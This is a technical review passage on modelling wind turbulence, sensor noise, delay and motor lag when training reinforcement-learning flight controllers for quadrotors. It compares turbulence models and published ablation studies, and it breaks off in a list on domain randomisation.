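Huang writes that a quadrotor responds most to gusts between one and ten rotor diameters long, or 0.13 to 1.3 metres for the racer's 5-inch propellers. By the calculation above, gusts this short barely move the drone, although they may disturb its attitude. But Huang used gusts 5 to 50 metres long in training, which seem better for testing position control.

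The 1-cosine gust takes little compute, is repeatable, and is also used in aircraft certification. But once its peak and length are fixed, nothing about it is random. A policy that always meets the same gust at the same moment can memorise the correction, so a training simulator has to vary the peak, length, direction and timing.

### Dryden and von Kármán turbulence

Real turbulence is a mixture of large, slow eddies and small, fast ones. A power spectral density, or spectrum for short, describes how much of the wind's variance comes from each frequency. Two standard spectra carry the names of the aerodynamicists Hugh Dryden and Theodore von Kármán. For gusts along the direction of the mean flow, they are

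$$\Phi_{D}(\Omega) = \sigma^2\,\frac{2L}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{1+(L\Omega)^2}, \qquad \Phi_{K}(\Omega) = \sigma^2\,\frac{2L}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{\left[1+(1.339\,L\Omega)^2\right]^{5/6}}$$

$\Omega$ is the spatial frequency in radians per metre, so short eddies have a high $\Omega$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the gusts, and $\sigma$ divided by the mean wind speed is the turbulence intensity. The length scale $L$ is roughly the distance over which the wind stays similar. In both models, integrating the spectrum from zero to infinity gives $\sigma^2$.

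The models differ at high frequencies, where the Dryden spectrum falls as $\Omega^{-2}$ and the von Kármán spectrum falls as $\Omega^{-5/3}$, as real turbulence does. For a drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind with $L = 10$ metres, the von Kármán model has a third more power than the Dryden model at 1.3 Hz and nearly three times as much at 13 Hz. But in the Dryden model only about 6% of the variance is above 1.3 Hz and 0.6% above 13 Hz, so the choice of model matters little for position errors and more for vibration or fast attitude control. Moorhouse and Heffley reach much the same conclusion for piloted aircraft.

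Sideways and vertical gusts have their own Dryden spectrum:

$$\Phi_{w}(\Omega) = \sigma_w^2\,\frac{L_w}{\pi}\,\frac{1+3(L_w\Omega)^2}{\left[1+(L_w\Omega)^2\right]^2}$$

Near the ground, vertical gusts are shorter and weaker than horizontal ones because the ground blocks them. Madden, in *Verifying Implementation of the Dryden Turbulence Model and MIL-F-8785 Gust Gradient*, gives the formulas that NASA's Langley Research Center uses in its flight simulators. At a height $h$ below 1,750 feet (533 metres), they are

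$$L_u = L_F^{2/3}\,h^{1/3}, \qquad L_w = h, \qquad \sigma_w = \sigma_u\left(\frac{h}{L_F}\right)^{1/3}$$

with $L_F = 533$ metres. Ten metres up, the horizontal length scale comes to 142 metres, the vertical one to 10 metres and the vertical gusts to about a quarter of the horizontal strength. Huang instead fixed the horizontal length scale at 10 metres, to keep it from confusing the comparison between wind models. The two choices give very different tests. In an 8 m/s wind, a length of 142 metres takes almost 18 seconds to pass a hovering drone, and one of 10 metres takes 1.25 seconds.

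These spectra were designed for aeroplanes, which fly through eddies so quickly that the eddies hardly change as they pass. Simulators therefore treat the turbulence as frozen and use the aircraft's speed to convert distance into time. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Discrete)* states that this approximation is valid only if the wind is slow compared with the aircraft's ground speed. A hovering drone has no ground speed, so the usual remedy is to let the mean wind carry the frozen eddies past the drone and to use the wind speed for $V$. This works reasonably well in a steady breeze, but in light, swirling air there is no clear speed to use.

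### A turbulence filter for a hovering drone

The Dryden model is popular because a short program can generate it. For gusts along the wind, it is equivalent to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull back towards zero:

$$du = -\frac{V}{L}\,u\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2V}{L}}\;dW$$

The first term makes an old gust fade over a time of about $L/V$, and the second adds new random changes. ($dW$ is the increment of a standard random walk, with variance $dt$.) In a simulator with time step $\Delta t$, the exact update is

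$$u_{k+1} = a\,u_k + \sigma\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\xi_k, \qquad a = e^{-V\Delta t/L}$$

where each $\xi_k$ is an independent normal random number with mean zero and variance one. The factor $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ keeps the variance constant, since $a^2\sigma^2 + (1-a^2)\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$.

Take a mean wind of 8 metres per second, a length scale of 10 metres, a turbulence intensity of 10% and 30 updates a second. Then $\sigma$ is 0.8 metres per second, and

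$$a = e^{-8/(30\times 10)} \approx 0.974, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{1-a^2} \approx 0.18\ \text{m/s}$$

At each step, the simulator keeps 97.4% of the current gust and adds a random change of typically 0.18 metres per second. The program should draw the first value with the full standard deviation of 0.8 metres per second. If it starts from zero, the first second or so of every episode will be too calm.

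MathWorks replaces $a$ with the approximation $1 - V\Delta t/L$, which is 0.973 in this example and makes the variance 1.4% too high. At the block's default step of 0.1 seconds, the excess would be 4%. The block also uses the same first-order filter for sideways and vertical gusts, although the spectrum it lists for them requires a second-order filter. The first-order filter still gives the right variance, but the slowest sideways gusts have twice the power specified by the Dryden spectrum.

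Habel and colleagues modelled the turbulence in their simulated fan wind as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with correlation times of 0.08 to 0.40 seconds. At 3.5 metres per second, those times correspond to eddies of roughly 0.3 to 1.4 metres. Eddies of that size are plausible for a small fan but much too small for outdoor wind.

### Why white noise is an easier test

A simpler program would use white noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres per second. A single reading from it looks just like a single reading from the filtered wind.

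The difference appears once the gusts act for a while. Averaged over one second, 30 independent gusts mostly cancel and leave a standard deviation of $0.8/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.15 metres per second. The filtered wind changes little in a second, so its average still has a standard deviation of 0.71. At low frequencies, its power is higher by a factor of

$$\frac{1+a}{1-a} \approx 75$$

When the wind is near 8 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds about 0.14 m/s² to the 2.59-kilogram drone's acceleration. With the same feedback controller as before, white noise produces a position error with a standard deviation of 0.4 centimetres, and the filtered wind produces one of 2.2 centimetres, about six times as much.

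White-noise wind is also easier to fly in when the simulator updates more often. At 120 updates a second, four times as many gusts cancel each other, and the position error is half as large, even though the stated wind strength is the same. The filtered wind does not have this problem, because $a$ adjusts to the time step.

### The white-noise convention and the factor of π

The discrete filter above contains no π, but programs that start from the continuous spectra often get a factor of π wrong. The US military handbook on the flying qualities of piloted aircraft warns that it is almost impossible to write such a program without an "error involving a factor of 2 or π".

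The trouble comes from two definitions of unit white noise. The Dryden spectrum above counts only positive frequencies, in radians. A filter built from its square root therefore needs noise with a density of 1 on that same scale. If the simulator draws a new random number every $\Delta t$ seconds, the number must have a variance of

$$\frac{\pi}{\Delta t}$$

Madden uses this scaling. Many control textbooks instead count positive and negative frequencies, in hertz, and under that convention unit white noise has a variance of $1/\Delta t$. Feeding that noise into the same filter makes the gust variance too small by a factor of π. The gusts then have only $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 56%, of the intended standard deviation, so turbulence labelled 0.8 metres per second has a standard deviation of 0.45.

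Sherman, in *A Brief Technical Note on Correction of Standard Atmospheric Turbulence Models*, found this shortfall and concluded that the standard spectra are incorrect. Sherman also calls it a 56% underestimation, but the gusts have 56% of their proper strength, so they are 44% too weak. Madden got the right variance from the standard spectra, so the error comes from mixing the conventions. Either convention works if the program uses it throughout. Murray (2022) writes the sideways Dryden spectrum without the π and pairs it with ordinary unit noise, which is consistent.

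The documentation of Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, appears to mismatch a Dryden turbulence filter and the noise that drives it. The filter contains $1/\pi$, but the noise has a density of 1. According to OpenModelica's *Modelica Noise.Blocks.Noise.BandLimitedWhiteNoise*, the noise variance is the power setting divided by the time step, and the default power is 1. By these formulas, the turbulence is 56% of its intended strength unless the user sets the power to π.

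### Vortices, gust fronts and fan jets

The Dryden and von Kármán models reproduce the average mix of eddies in real wind, but not its distinct structures, such as vortices, sudden fronts and narrow jets. A simulator can add these individually.

The Oseen vortex is a common model of a single swirl. At a distance $r$ from its centre, the air circles at

$$v(r) = \frac{\Gamma}{2\pi r}\left[1-e^{-r^2/r_c^2}\right]$$

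where $\Gamma$ sets the strength and $r_c$ the radius of the core. The speed is zero at the centre, peaks just outside the core radius and then falls off. Suppose a vortex with a core radius of 0.5 metres and a peak speed of 2 metres per second drifts over a hovering drone at 8 metres per second. The sideways wind then swings from 2 metres per second in one direction to 2 in the other in about 0.14 seconds. In the filtered turbulence from the earlier example, a change of 4 metres per second in so short a time would be about ten standard deviations from the usual.

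A gust front is a lasting change. If it reaches the drone at time zero, the wind it adds is

$$w(t) = \frac{\Delta U}{2}\left[1+\tanh\left(\frac{U_f\,t}{\delta}\right)\right]$$

where $\Delta U$ is the size of the jump, $\delta$ the thickness of the front and $U_f$ its speed. With a thickness of 2 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second, the wind goes from 10% to 90% of its new value in 0.55 seconds and then stays there.

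Huang embedded vortices and fronts in ordinary turbulence and chose their strengths to keep the total variance the same. The resulting wind has more of the rare, large gusts and is calmer between them.

Habel and colleagues modelled the jet of a fan. Along its centre line, the speed falls with distance $x$ as

$$u_c(x) = u_0\,\frac{0.2}{0.2+x}$$

and the jet widens by 18 centimetres per metre. A jet that leaves the fan at 10 metres per second has slowed to 1.7 one metre away, where it is a few tens of centimetres wide. A drone crossing it at 1 metre per second gets a push that lasts around half a second. Here the wind depends strongly on where the drone is, so a policy can avoid some of the disturbance by choosing another path.

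### Wind from large-eddy simulation

Large-eddy simulation computes the wind from the equations of fluid motion. It divides the air into a grid of cells and calculates how eddies larger than a cell move and break up. Smaller eddies mainly drain energy from the larger ones, so the simulation represents them by adding viscosity. Streaks and bursts of wind then form without being specified in advance.

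Huang simulated a block of air 200 metres long, 200 metres wide and 100 metres high, with cells about 0.8 metres across. The final ten-minute record took about 20 hours to compute on 16 processor threads. The drone simulator then applied the recorded wind to the drone, but did not model the drone's effect on the air.

This source of wind is in some ways the most realistic here, but it is coarse in space and time. The cells are more than three times as wide as Huang's 22-centimetre racer, and the smallest eddies that such a grid can represent span several cells. Huang also saved the wind only every half second and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. For a hovering drone, two samples a second are too few to reproduce any gust above 1 Hz. Huang reports that the simulated air carried up to 100 times as much power as the statistical turbulence between 0.3 and 10 Hz. Above 1 Hz, much of that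 power probably comes from the interpolation.

Another difficulty is that Huang matched the wind models at a height of 10 metres, but the drones hovered at 1 metre. At 10 metres, the simulated air had a mean speed of 7.8 metres per second and a turbulence intensity of 10%. At 1.2 metres, the recorded height nearest the drones, the mean speed was 5.1 metres per second and the standard deviation of the gusts was 1.15 metres per second, which is an intensity of 23%. The drones therefore flew in a slower but gustier wind than the one at the reference height.

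### What the models leave out

Standard turbulence models use a normal distribution with a constant variance, but real wind is patchy. Suppose gusts have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second for 90% of the time and 2.04 for the other 10%. The overall standard deviation is 0.8. Gusts above 3.2 metres per second, in either direction, occur 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.006% in steady turbulence with the same overall standard deviation. A model can therefore match the variance and spectrum of real wind and still underestimate the frequency of rare, large gusts by this much, and those gusts are the ones most likely to cause a crash.

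Pilots notice when a simulator's turbulence is normally distributed. Moorhouse and Heffley report that in such simulators a correcting gust follows each disturbance so reliably that a pilot can let the aircraft fly "hands off". Patchy turbulence models fix this but make results vary more from run to run, so a test needs more flights.

Most drone simulators also apply the wind at a single point, the centre of mass. A real gust can hit one side of the aircraft harder than the other and rotate it. Aeroplane simulators approximate this by treating the wind's gradient across the wing as a rotation of the aircraft. Madden reports that, for a compact aeroplane, the single-point method is accurate to about 10% only for eddies at least 60 times as long as the wing's chord (its width from front to back). Adding the gradients lowers that minimum to 6 times the chord. For a small aeroplane with a 20-centimetre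 chord flying at 15 metres per second, the single-point method is therefore that accurate only for gusts up to about 1.25 Hz. Moorhouse and Heffley are more doubtful about gradients and cite work suggesting that including the usual terms may be no more accurate than ignoring them.

For a quadrotor, the most serious omission may be the effect of wind on the propellers. A propeller's thrust depends on how fast air already flows through it. In hover, each propeller of the racer pulls air down at about

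$$v_i = \sqrt{\frac{mg/4}{2\rho A}} \approx 8\ \text{m/s}$$

where $A$ is the area swept by the propeller. An updraught of 2 metres per second changes that flow by a quarter, which changes the thrust noticeably. A simple drag formula misses this. With the vertical drag area of 0.10 m² that Al Tasim and Sun used, the same updraught pushes their drone with only 1% of its weight.

### How to check a wind generator

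Madden checks that the generated wind has zero mean, a variance of $\sigma^2$, and a spectrum that matches the formula. The spectrum needs its own check because white noise with the right standard deviation passes the first two checks. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a Dryden spectrum falls with a slope of -2 at high frequencies and a von Kármán spectrum with a slope of -5/3, while the spectrum of white noise is flat.

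These checks can find bugs. Langley's old code joined successive random numbers with straight lines before filtering them, which smoothed the noise and lost up to 7% of the variance. For the gradients across the wing, the loss reached 19%. Almost all of the error disappeared when the code instead held each random number constant until the next one.

The record has to be long, because neighbouring values of the wind are similar and add little information. For the Dryden filter, the relative error in a variance measured over a time $t$ is typically

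$$\sqrt{\frac{2L}{Vt}}$$

In the hovering example, that is 29% for a 30-second flight and 6% for a ten-minute one. Sherman's simulations agree with the formula. In 10,000 records, each 100 correlation times long, the measured standard deviation varied by 7%, which corresponds to 14% in the variance. One flight can therefore be much windier than another even when the generator is correct, so comparisons between controllers should use the same gusts for each.

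Checking the spectrum precisely takes far more data. Madden's formula gives about 1.4 million points for the hovering example, or 13 hours of simulated wind, but a computer can generate that in seconds.

Huang checked the statistical turbulence over eight ten-minute records. The variance was within 0.3% of its target, and the spectral slopes were -1.64 to -1.66 for von Kármán and -1.94 to -1.96 for Dryden. With the filter above, chance alone would typically cause an error of about 2% in the variance. Huang's generator probably did better because it adds up sine waves with amplitudes taken from the spectrum. For the large-eddy simulation, Huang compared the two halves of the record. In the first, five-minute version, the halves differed by up to 40%. Doubling the length reduced the difference to about 5% at the height where the drones flew.

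### Wind in common training environments

A simulator that uses von Kármán turbulence may not produce every eddy in the spectrum. Al Tasim and Sun generated their turbulence on a grid of 64 points per side across a cube 1,200 metres wide. The points are almost 19 metres apart, so the shortest eddy they can represent is about 37 metres long. At a relative speed of 12 metres per second, such an eddy takes about three seconds to pass. Their drone therefore met only slow changes in the wind, without the quick gusts that the spectrum also contains.

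Many environments have no wind unless the user adds it. The drag formula in gym-pybullet-drones, an open-source quadrotor simulator, assumes still air, as does that of the Delft racing simulator. Huang's extension to gym-pybullet-drones subtracts the wind velocity from the drone's velocity in the drag formula and leaves the rest unchanged.

The drone maker Parrot includes wind in its simulator. According to *About simulated wind*, a filter smooths each change in the wind so that the speed doesn't jump, but the effects of height and terrain are off by default. Parrot's *params wind* also lists ready-made gusts of medium or high intensity, which repeat in a loop. These gusts are convenient for comparing controllers, but a policy trained on them could learn the repeating pattern.

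LunarLander is a simple game in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement-learning environments. The player lands a small spacecraft by firing its engines. Wind is off by default. When a user switches it on, the game pushes the lander sideways with a force proportional to

$$\tanh\left[\sin\big(2k(t+C)\big)+\sin\big(\pi k(t+C)\big)\right], \qquad k = 0.01$$

according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page. Here $t$ counts the steps of the game, and a second function of the same kind twists the lander. The programmer who proposed the option, jjshoots (2022), described it as a simpler substitute for a Dryden wind field.

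The only random part of the wind is the offset $C$, which the game draws once per episode. The two sine waves repeat every 314 and 200 steps, or about 6 and 4 seconds at the game's 50 steps a second, so the wind takes a couple of seconds to swing from one side to the other. The force doesn't depend on the lander's speed, so drifting with the wind doesn't reduce it. A policy trained with this option learns to handle slow, smooth pushes that roughly cancel over an episode, but its training never includes sharp gusts or steady wind from one side.

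## Sensor noise, delay and motor lag

Even in still air, a flight controller's sensor readings are slightly wrong and late, and its motors take time to respond to commands. These errors and delays matter more in wind because the controller has more to correct.

### A model of a sensor

A simulator can compute a sensor's $k$-th reading as

$$y_k = x(t_k-\tau) + b_k + n_k, \qquad b_{k+1} = b_k + \sigma_b\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_k$$

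Here $x$ is the true value, $\tau$ is the delay and $n_k$ is white noise. The bias $b_k$ is a persistent error that drifts slowly, changing by a small random step at each reading. The controller uses each reading until the next one arrives.

Al Tasim and Sun gave their simulated quadrotor this set of sensors, each with a drifting bias as well as white noise:

| Sensor | Quantity | Readings per second | White noise (standard deviation) |
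|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Position | 10 | 0.7 m |
| GPS | Velocity | 10 | 0.15 m/s |
| Barometer | Altitude | 25 | 0.8 m |
| Attitude estimate | Roll and pitch | 50 | 0.6° |
| Attitude estimate | Heading | 50 | 1.5° |
| Gyroscope | Rotation rate | 200 | 0.3°/s |
| Accelerometer | Acceleration | 200 | 0.05 m/s² |

The sensor specifications include no separate delay, but a low sampling rate creates one. A GPS position can be 0.1 seconds old before the next one arrives, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre in that time. None of the sensors measures wind, so a separate network has to estimate it from the drone's motion.

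### Why bias does more harm than white noise

As with gusts, white noise mostly cancels out, but bias accumulates. Suppose a drone estimates its tilt by adding up gyroscope readings for a minute. White noise of 0.3° per second causes a typical error of 0.16°, while a constant bias of the same size causes an error of 18°. Accelerometer errors grow even faster, because acceleration has to be summed twice to get position. After ten seconds, white noise of 0.05 m/s² shifts the estimated position by about 6 centimetres, and a bias of the same size shifts it by 2.5 metres. This is why a Kalman filter keeps correcting the inertial estimate with a camera or GPS.

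Those correcting sensors have biases too. The feedback controller from the earlier sections accelerates the drone back towards its target by 4 m/s² per metre of error. If it receives exact velocity readings and GPS positions with 0.7 metres of white noise, the drone typically wanders about 16 centimetres from its target. If the positions instead have a constant bias of 0.7 metres, the drone hovers 0.7 metres away. An accumulated-sum term can't fix this, because the measured error is zero.

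The sum does help with a tilt bias. If the attitude estimate is wrong by 0.6°, the thrust accelerates the drone sideways at 0.1 m/s², the same acceleration a steady 3.4 m/s wind would give it. Without the sum, the drone settles 2.6 cm off target.

In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) flew a real Crazyflie in a figure-eight using a classical controller with and without its integral terms, which sum past errors. Switching these terms off raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.20 metres. Their learned policy, which had no memory, averaged 0.19 metres. The comparison doesn't isolate sensor bias, because the integral terms also correct for a wrong thrust estimate or a badly balanced drone.

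Training simulators often leave out bias. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) models drift in the state estimate as zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre in position. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses the same kind of noise at the same strength. Such noise prepares a policy for jitter but not for an estimate that slowly moves away from the true state.

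### How delay destabilises a drone

A controller with old readings keeps correcting an error that it has already removed, so it overshoots. How much delay it tolerates depends on how fast it acts. Consider a controller for the tilt angle $\theta$:

$$\ddot{\theta}(t) = -40\,\dot{\theta}(t-\tau) - 400\,\theta(t-\tau)$$

Without delay, this is the position controller from before, sped up ten times. It becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 32 milliseconds, whereas the position controller tolerates 320. (Engineers call this limit the delay margin.)

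Motor lag reduces the delay that the tilt controller can tolerate. With motors that close 63% of the gap to a new speed in 25 milliseconds, like those of the Delft racing drone, the controller tolerates only 18 milliseconds of delay. If the motors take more than 100 milliseconds to close the same share of the gap, the controller is unstable even when its readings have no delay. A policy trained in a simulator with instant motors could learn a similar control law and get an excellent score there.

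Filtering reduces sensor noise but adds delay. A simple 30 Hz low-pass filter on a sensor read 500 times a second removes more than half of the white noise but delays the signal by about 5 milliseconds. Molchanov and colleagues removed one gyroscope filter from their Crazyflie and weakened another. Their policy then oscillated much less, so the benefit of a shorter delay outweighed the harm from extra noise.

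### What delay hides

Delay also hides part of the drone's state. If readings are $d$ steps old and the motion is linear, the present state is

$$x_k = A^d x_{k-d} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} A^{i-1}\left(B u_{k-i} + w_{k-i}\right)$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the drone's motion and its response to commands. The old reading supplies $x_{k-d}$. It doesn't include the effect of the commands $u$ given since then, but a policy that records its own actions can work that out. Without that record, the policy can't distinguish a drone that has just started a hard roll from one that hasn't. The last term, $w$, is the push from gusts since the reading, which can't be worked out from past actions.

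Small drones usually don't measure their propeller speeds, and motor lag makes those speeds hard to infer from the latest command alone. The speed of a lagging motor is a weighted average of past commands. The latest command has a weight of only $1-e^{-\Delta t/T}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between commands and $T$ is the motor's time constant, the time it takes to close 63% of the gap between its current and commanded speeds. The simulated quadcopter in *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) has a motor time constant of 76 milliseconds and a time step of 5 milliseconds. Its policy observes its previous action, but at one action per step, that action accounts for only about 6% of the motor speed.

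Other designs use longer histories. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, gave their policy its last four commands, which cover 67 milliseconds. Saj and colleagues used 32 past observations covering 0.64 seconds, each paired with the preceding action.

Real delays also vary. Holding every command in a buffer until the longest possible delay has passed makes the delay constant, but as *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out, every command then has the worst-case delay, even if most would have arrived much sooner. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains the policy with latencies drawn from between 4 and 36 milliseconds, so it has to handle the whole range.

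### Removing one training component at a time

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2024) provide the clearest evidence on which of these effects a simulator needs, in *Learning to Fly in Seconds*. Their policy directly commands the motor speeds of a 27-gram Crazyflie. They removed one training component at a time and trained each version from 50 seeds. They then flew the policies from the first ten seeds on the real drone, without picking the best.

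Each policy had to hold a position for 20 seconds and fly four laps of a figure-eight. Short training took 300,000 simulated steps and long training 3 million. The table gives the number of flights out of ten that did not crash and the average horizontal error of the successful flights in the last test.

| Component removed | Hold position, short training | Figure-eight, short training | Figure-eight, long training | Error, long training (m) |
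|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Observation noise | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Reward recalculation | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Exploration-noise decay | 9 | 8 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Disturbances | 9 | 8 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Asymmetric actor-critic | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Action history | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Curriculum | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Rotor delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Asymmetric actor-critic and curriculum | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.26 |

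Removing observation noise from training changed little. Two policies crashed in one test, both trained without noise, but if noise made no difference, both crashes would still fall in that group about 24% of the time. After long training, the policies trained without noise were more accurate than those trained with it.

Eschmann and colleagues modelled the motor lag with a time constant of 0.15 seconds, and none of the policies trained without this lag could fly.

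Removing the action history caused half the flights to crash after short training and all ten to crash after long training. Eschmann and colleagues think that the longer training overfitted these policies to the simulator. In simulation, the policies still lasted an average of 300 steps per episode, compared with 366 for the full method, so the simulated results gave little indication that every flight would crash. If a motor has a time constant of 0.15 seconds and receives 100 commands a second, about 35 past commands account for 90% of its speed.

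The disturbances were a random force and torque that stayed constant for a whole episode, rather like a steady wind. Removing them also changed little, but the measured flights were in an indoor laboratory and didn't test wind. The team mentions that in informal trials the full method seemed the most robust in turbulent wind.

The other rows concern how the policy learns. The curriculum gradually raises the penalties in the reward, and reward recalculation updates stored experience to match. During training, the asymmetric actor-critic gives the true motor speeds and disturbances to the network that estimates future reward. Exploration-noise decay makes the policy's trial actions less random as training goes on.

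Molchanov and colleagues had found a much smaller effect of motor lag on the same type of drone. When flying a figure-eight, the policy trained in the full simulator had an error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.21 for the policy trained without motor lag and 0.24 for the one trained without sensor and motor noise. The policy trained without lag often overshot but still flew, and on the largest of their three drones its error was slightly smaller than that of the policy trained with lag.

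Policy selection may explain part of the disagreement. Molchanov and colleagues trained five seeds per version, kept the two with the best training scores and chose the smoother one by eye. When Eschmann and colleagues repeated that method with ten seeds, none of the policies could fly the real drone. A policy released by Molchanov's team did fly, but with large oscillations. The 2019 result therefore seems to show what a carefully chosen policy can withstand, while the later one shows how a typical policy performs.

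The two teams also differ on noise, but Molchanov and colleagues removed sensor noise and motor noise together. Random motor errors push the drone around, so training with them may help even if training with noisy sensor readings doesn't.

### The type of command matters

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, compared policies that output three types of command: the thrust of each rotor, the total thrust with the body's rotation rates, or a velocity. With the last two, a classical controller on the drone converts the command into rotor thrusts.

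They trained ten policies of each type and tested them in two simulators. The first matched the training conditions. The second had more accurate aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond control delay, and the policies tested in it were trained with varied vehicle parameters. The table gives average position errors in centimetres.

| Command | Hover, matched | Hover, mismatched | Fastest track, matched | Fastest track, mismatched |
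|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-rotor thrust | 1.0 | 11.3 | 9.2 | crash |
| Total thrust and body rates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Velocity | 7.0 | 6.7 | 197.9 | 176.7 |

Velocity commands tolerated the change but were too imprecise for fast flight. Body-rate commands were nearly as robust and far more accurate.

Because the second simulator changed several things at once, the team also varied the delay alone. Single-rotor policies were again the most sensitive. Body-rate policies hovered normally with delays of up to 60 milliseconds, but crashed on a racing track with a 60-millisecond delay. On the fastest track, the drone turns at up to 11.6 radians per second, so it can rotate by 40° in that time.

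The tilt calculation above explains the difference. With body-rate commands, the fast loop that keeps the drone from tipping over runs on board with fresh gyroscope readings, so the delay affects only the slower outer loop. Learning isn't the cause, since a classical optimising controller that commanded individual rotors also crashed on two tracks in the second simulator.

On the real drone, wireless communication added 60 milliseconds of latency, so the team could not fly the single-rotor policies. This is a strong argument against sending motor commands over a slow link. Learned policies can still command the motors directly when they run on the drone itself, as MonoRace and the policies of Eschmann and colleagues do.

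Later work fits this pattern. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a body-rate policy with a motor time constant 30% too high. Its error on the real Crazyflie rose only from 0.028 to 0.036 metres, whereas a mass 30% too high made the flights fail. Adding the previous action to the policy's input made it perform slightly worse in simulation. Because an onboard controller controlled the motors, the policy had less need for a record of its commands.

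Body-rate control doesn't make exact motor modelling unnecessary for every robot, and some robots need both motor lag and delay simulated in training. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports that the policy for its transforming robot transferred to hardware only after training included a motor model and a 20-millisecond observation delay. The paper doesn't report how much each change contributed.

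### Motor chatter

A policy also turns noisy readings into noisy commands. Around hover, a small measurement error $n$ changes the command by roughly $Kn$, where $K$ is the policy's gain. With the tilt controller above, attitude noise of 0.6° changes the commanded angular acceleration by about 4 rad/s². On Al Tasim and Sun's quadrotor, each motor's commanded thrust then typically jumps by about a tenth of its hover value, 50 times a second. The motors are too slow to follow fully, so the drone barely moves, but the rapid changes waste energy and heat the motors.

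Chatter can also occur without noise, because rapid switching has no downside in an ideal simulator unless the reward penalises it. This happened with the early MonoRace policy that overheated its motors. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that jerky commands strain real rotors and reduce control authority.

The usual remedy is to penalise the change between successive commands. For a hovering drone with white measurement noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change is

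$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u_k-u_{k-1})^2\right] = 2K^2\sigma^2$$

Halving the gain cuts a penalty on this quantity to a quarter, but it also makes the drone respond less strongly to a gust. If the position gain is half as large and there is no accumulated sum of past errors, a steady wind pushes the drone twice as far. A policy with memory can do better by averaging several readings before it acts.

Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of smoothing commands on a real Crazyflie. The table gives the average error in metres on a figure-eight at three speeds.

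| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip large commands | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.310 |
| Low-pass filter on commands | failed | failed | failed |
| Penalise acceleration | 0.183 | 0.329 | failed |
| Penalise jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) | 0.024 | 0.047 | failed |
| Penalise snap (the rate of change of jerk) | 0.026 | failed | failed |
| Penalise large commands | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
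| Penalise changes in command | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.051 |

Penalising changes in command worked best at every speed. The filter may have failed because it delays the commands. The team set the penalty's weight to 0.4 times that of the task reward, since some fast flights failed at 0.2 and larger weights made the drone less agile. They flew only one policy per method, chosen at random from three seeds, so the ranking of methods with similar errors is uncertain.

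Filters are not always harmful. Al Tasim and Sun smooth their policy's commands, limit how fast the commands can change and penalise changes. The policy trains with the smoother and limiter in place, and it only adds corrections to a classical controller, so the drone would still fly without the policy. They tested this combination only in simulation.

### A jet controller trained on perfect sensors

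In one simulation, a learned controller coped with biased sensor noise and gusts without having trained on either. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) describes two networks trained to fly a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation 500 business jet. One network controlled altitude by choosing a pitch angle, and the other moved the control surfaces. Both were trained with ideal sensors.

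They then added white noise and constant biases measured on the real aircraft's sensors, along with two upward gusts of 15 feet per second (4.6 m/s), each lasting three seconds. The jet remained stable, and its tracking errors were similar to those with ideal sensors. The commands became slightly noisy, but this did not visibly affect the aircraft's motion.

Some of this robustness comes from the design. The surface network outputs a small change to a control surface's position, at most about a hundredth of the actuator limits per step, rather than the position itself. Noise in successive changes mostly cancels out, while a lasting error keeps moving the surface until the error shrinks, much as it would in a controller that sums past errors. The network also receives the current surface command, which is the sum of its past changes. Dally and van Kampen chose small changes because direct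 commands were noisy in early tests.

The test was also fairly mild. The jet's gyroscopes had white noise of about 0.04° per second, an eighth of the level in Al Tasim and Sun's model, and constant biases of less than 0.002° per second. At 90 m/s, a 4.6 m/s updraught changes the angle of attack by only 2.9°, compared with 7.6° for the small aeroplane in the previous section. A business jet is also much more stable than a quadrotor, and this one already had a yaw damper, a separate system that suppresses side-to-side swings.

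Training was still unreliable, with only 7 of 27 runs (26%) producing controllers that met the accuracy target on the standard flight without noise or gusts. The noise and gust test was a single flight with one successful pair of networks, so it shows that training on ideal sensors can be enough, but not how often it is.

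## Training in random wind, and how realistic that wind must be

Most teams that add wind to a simulator use domain randomisation. They draw a new wind for each flight so that the policy can't memorise the correction for any one wind.

### Domain randomisation

The training loop has four steps:

1. Draw the properties of the wind at random, such as its mean speed, direction and turbulence intensity.
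2. Fly an episode in that wind, usually without giving the policy these values.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm.
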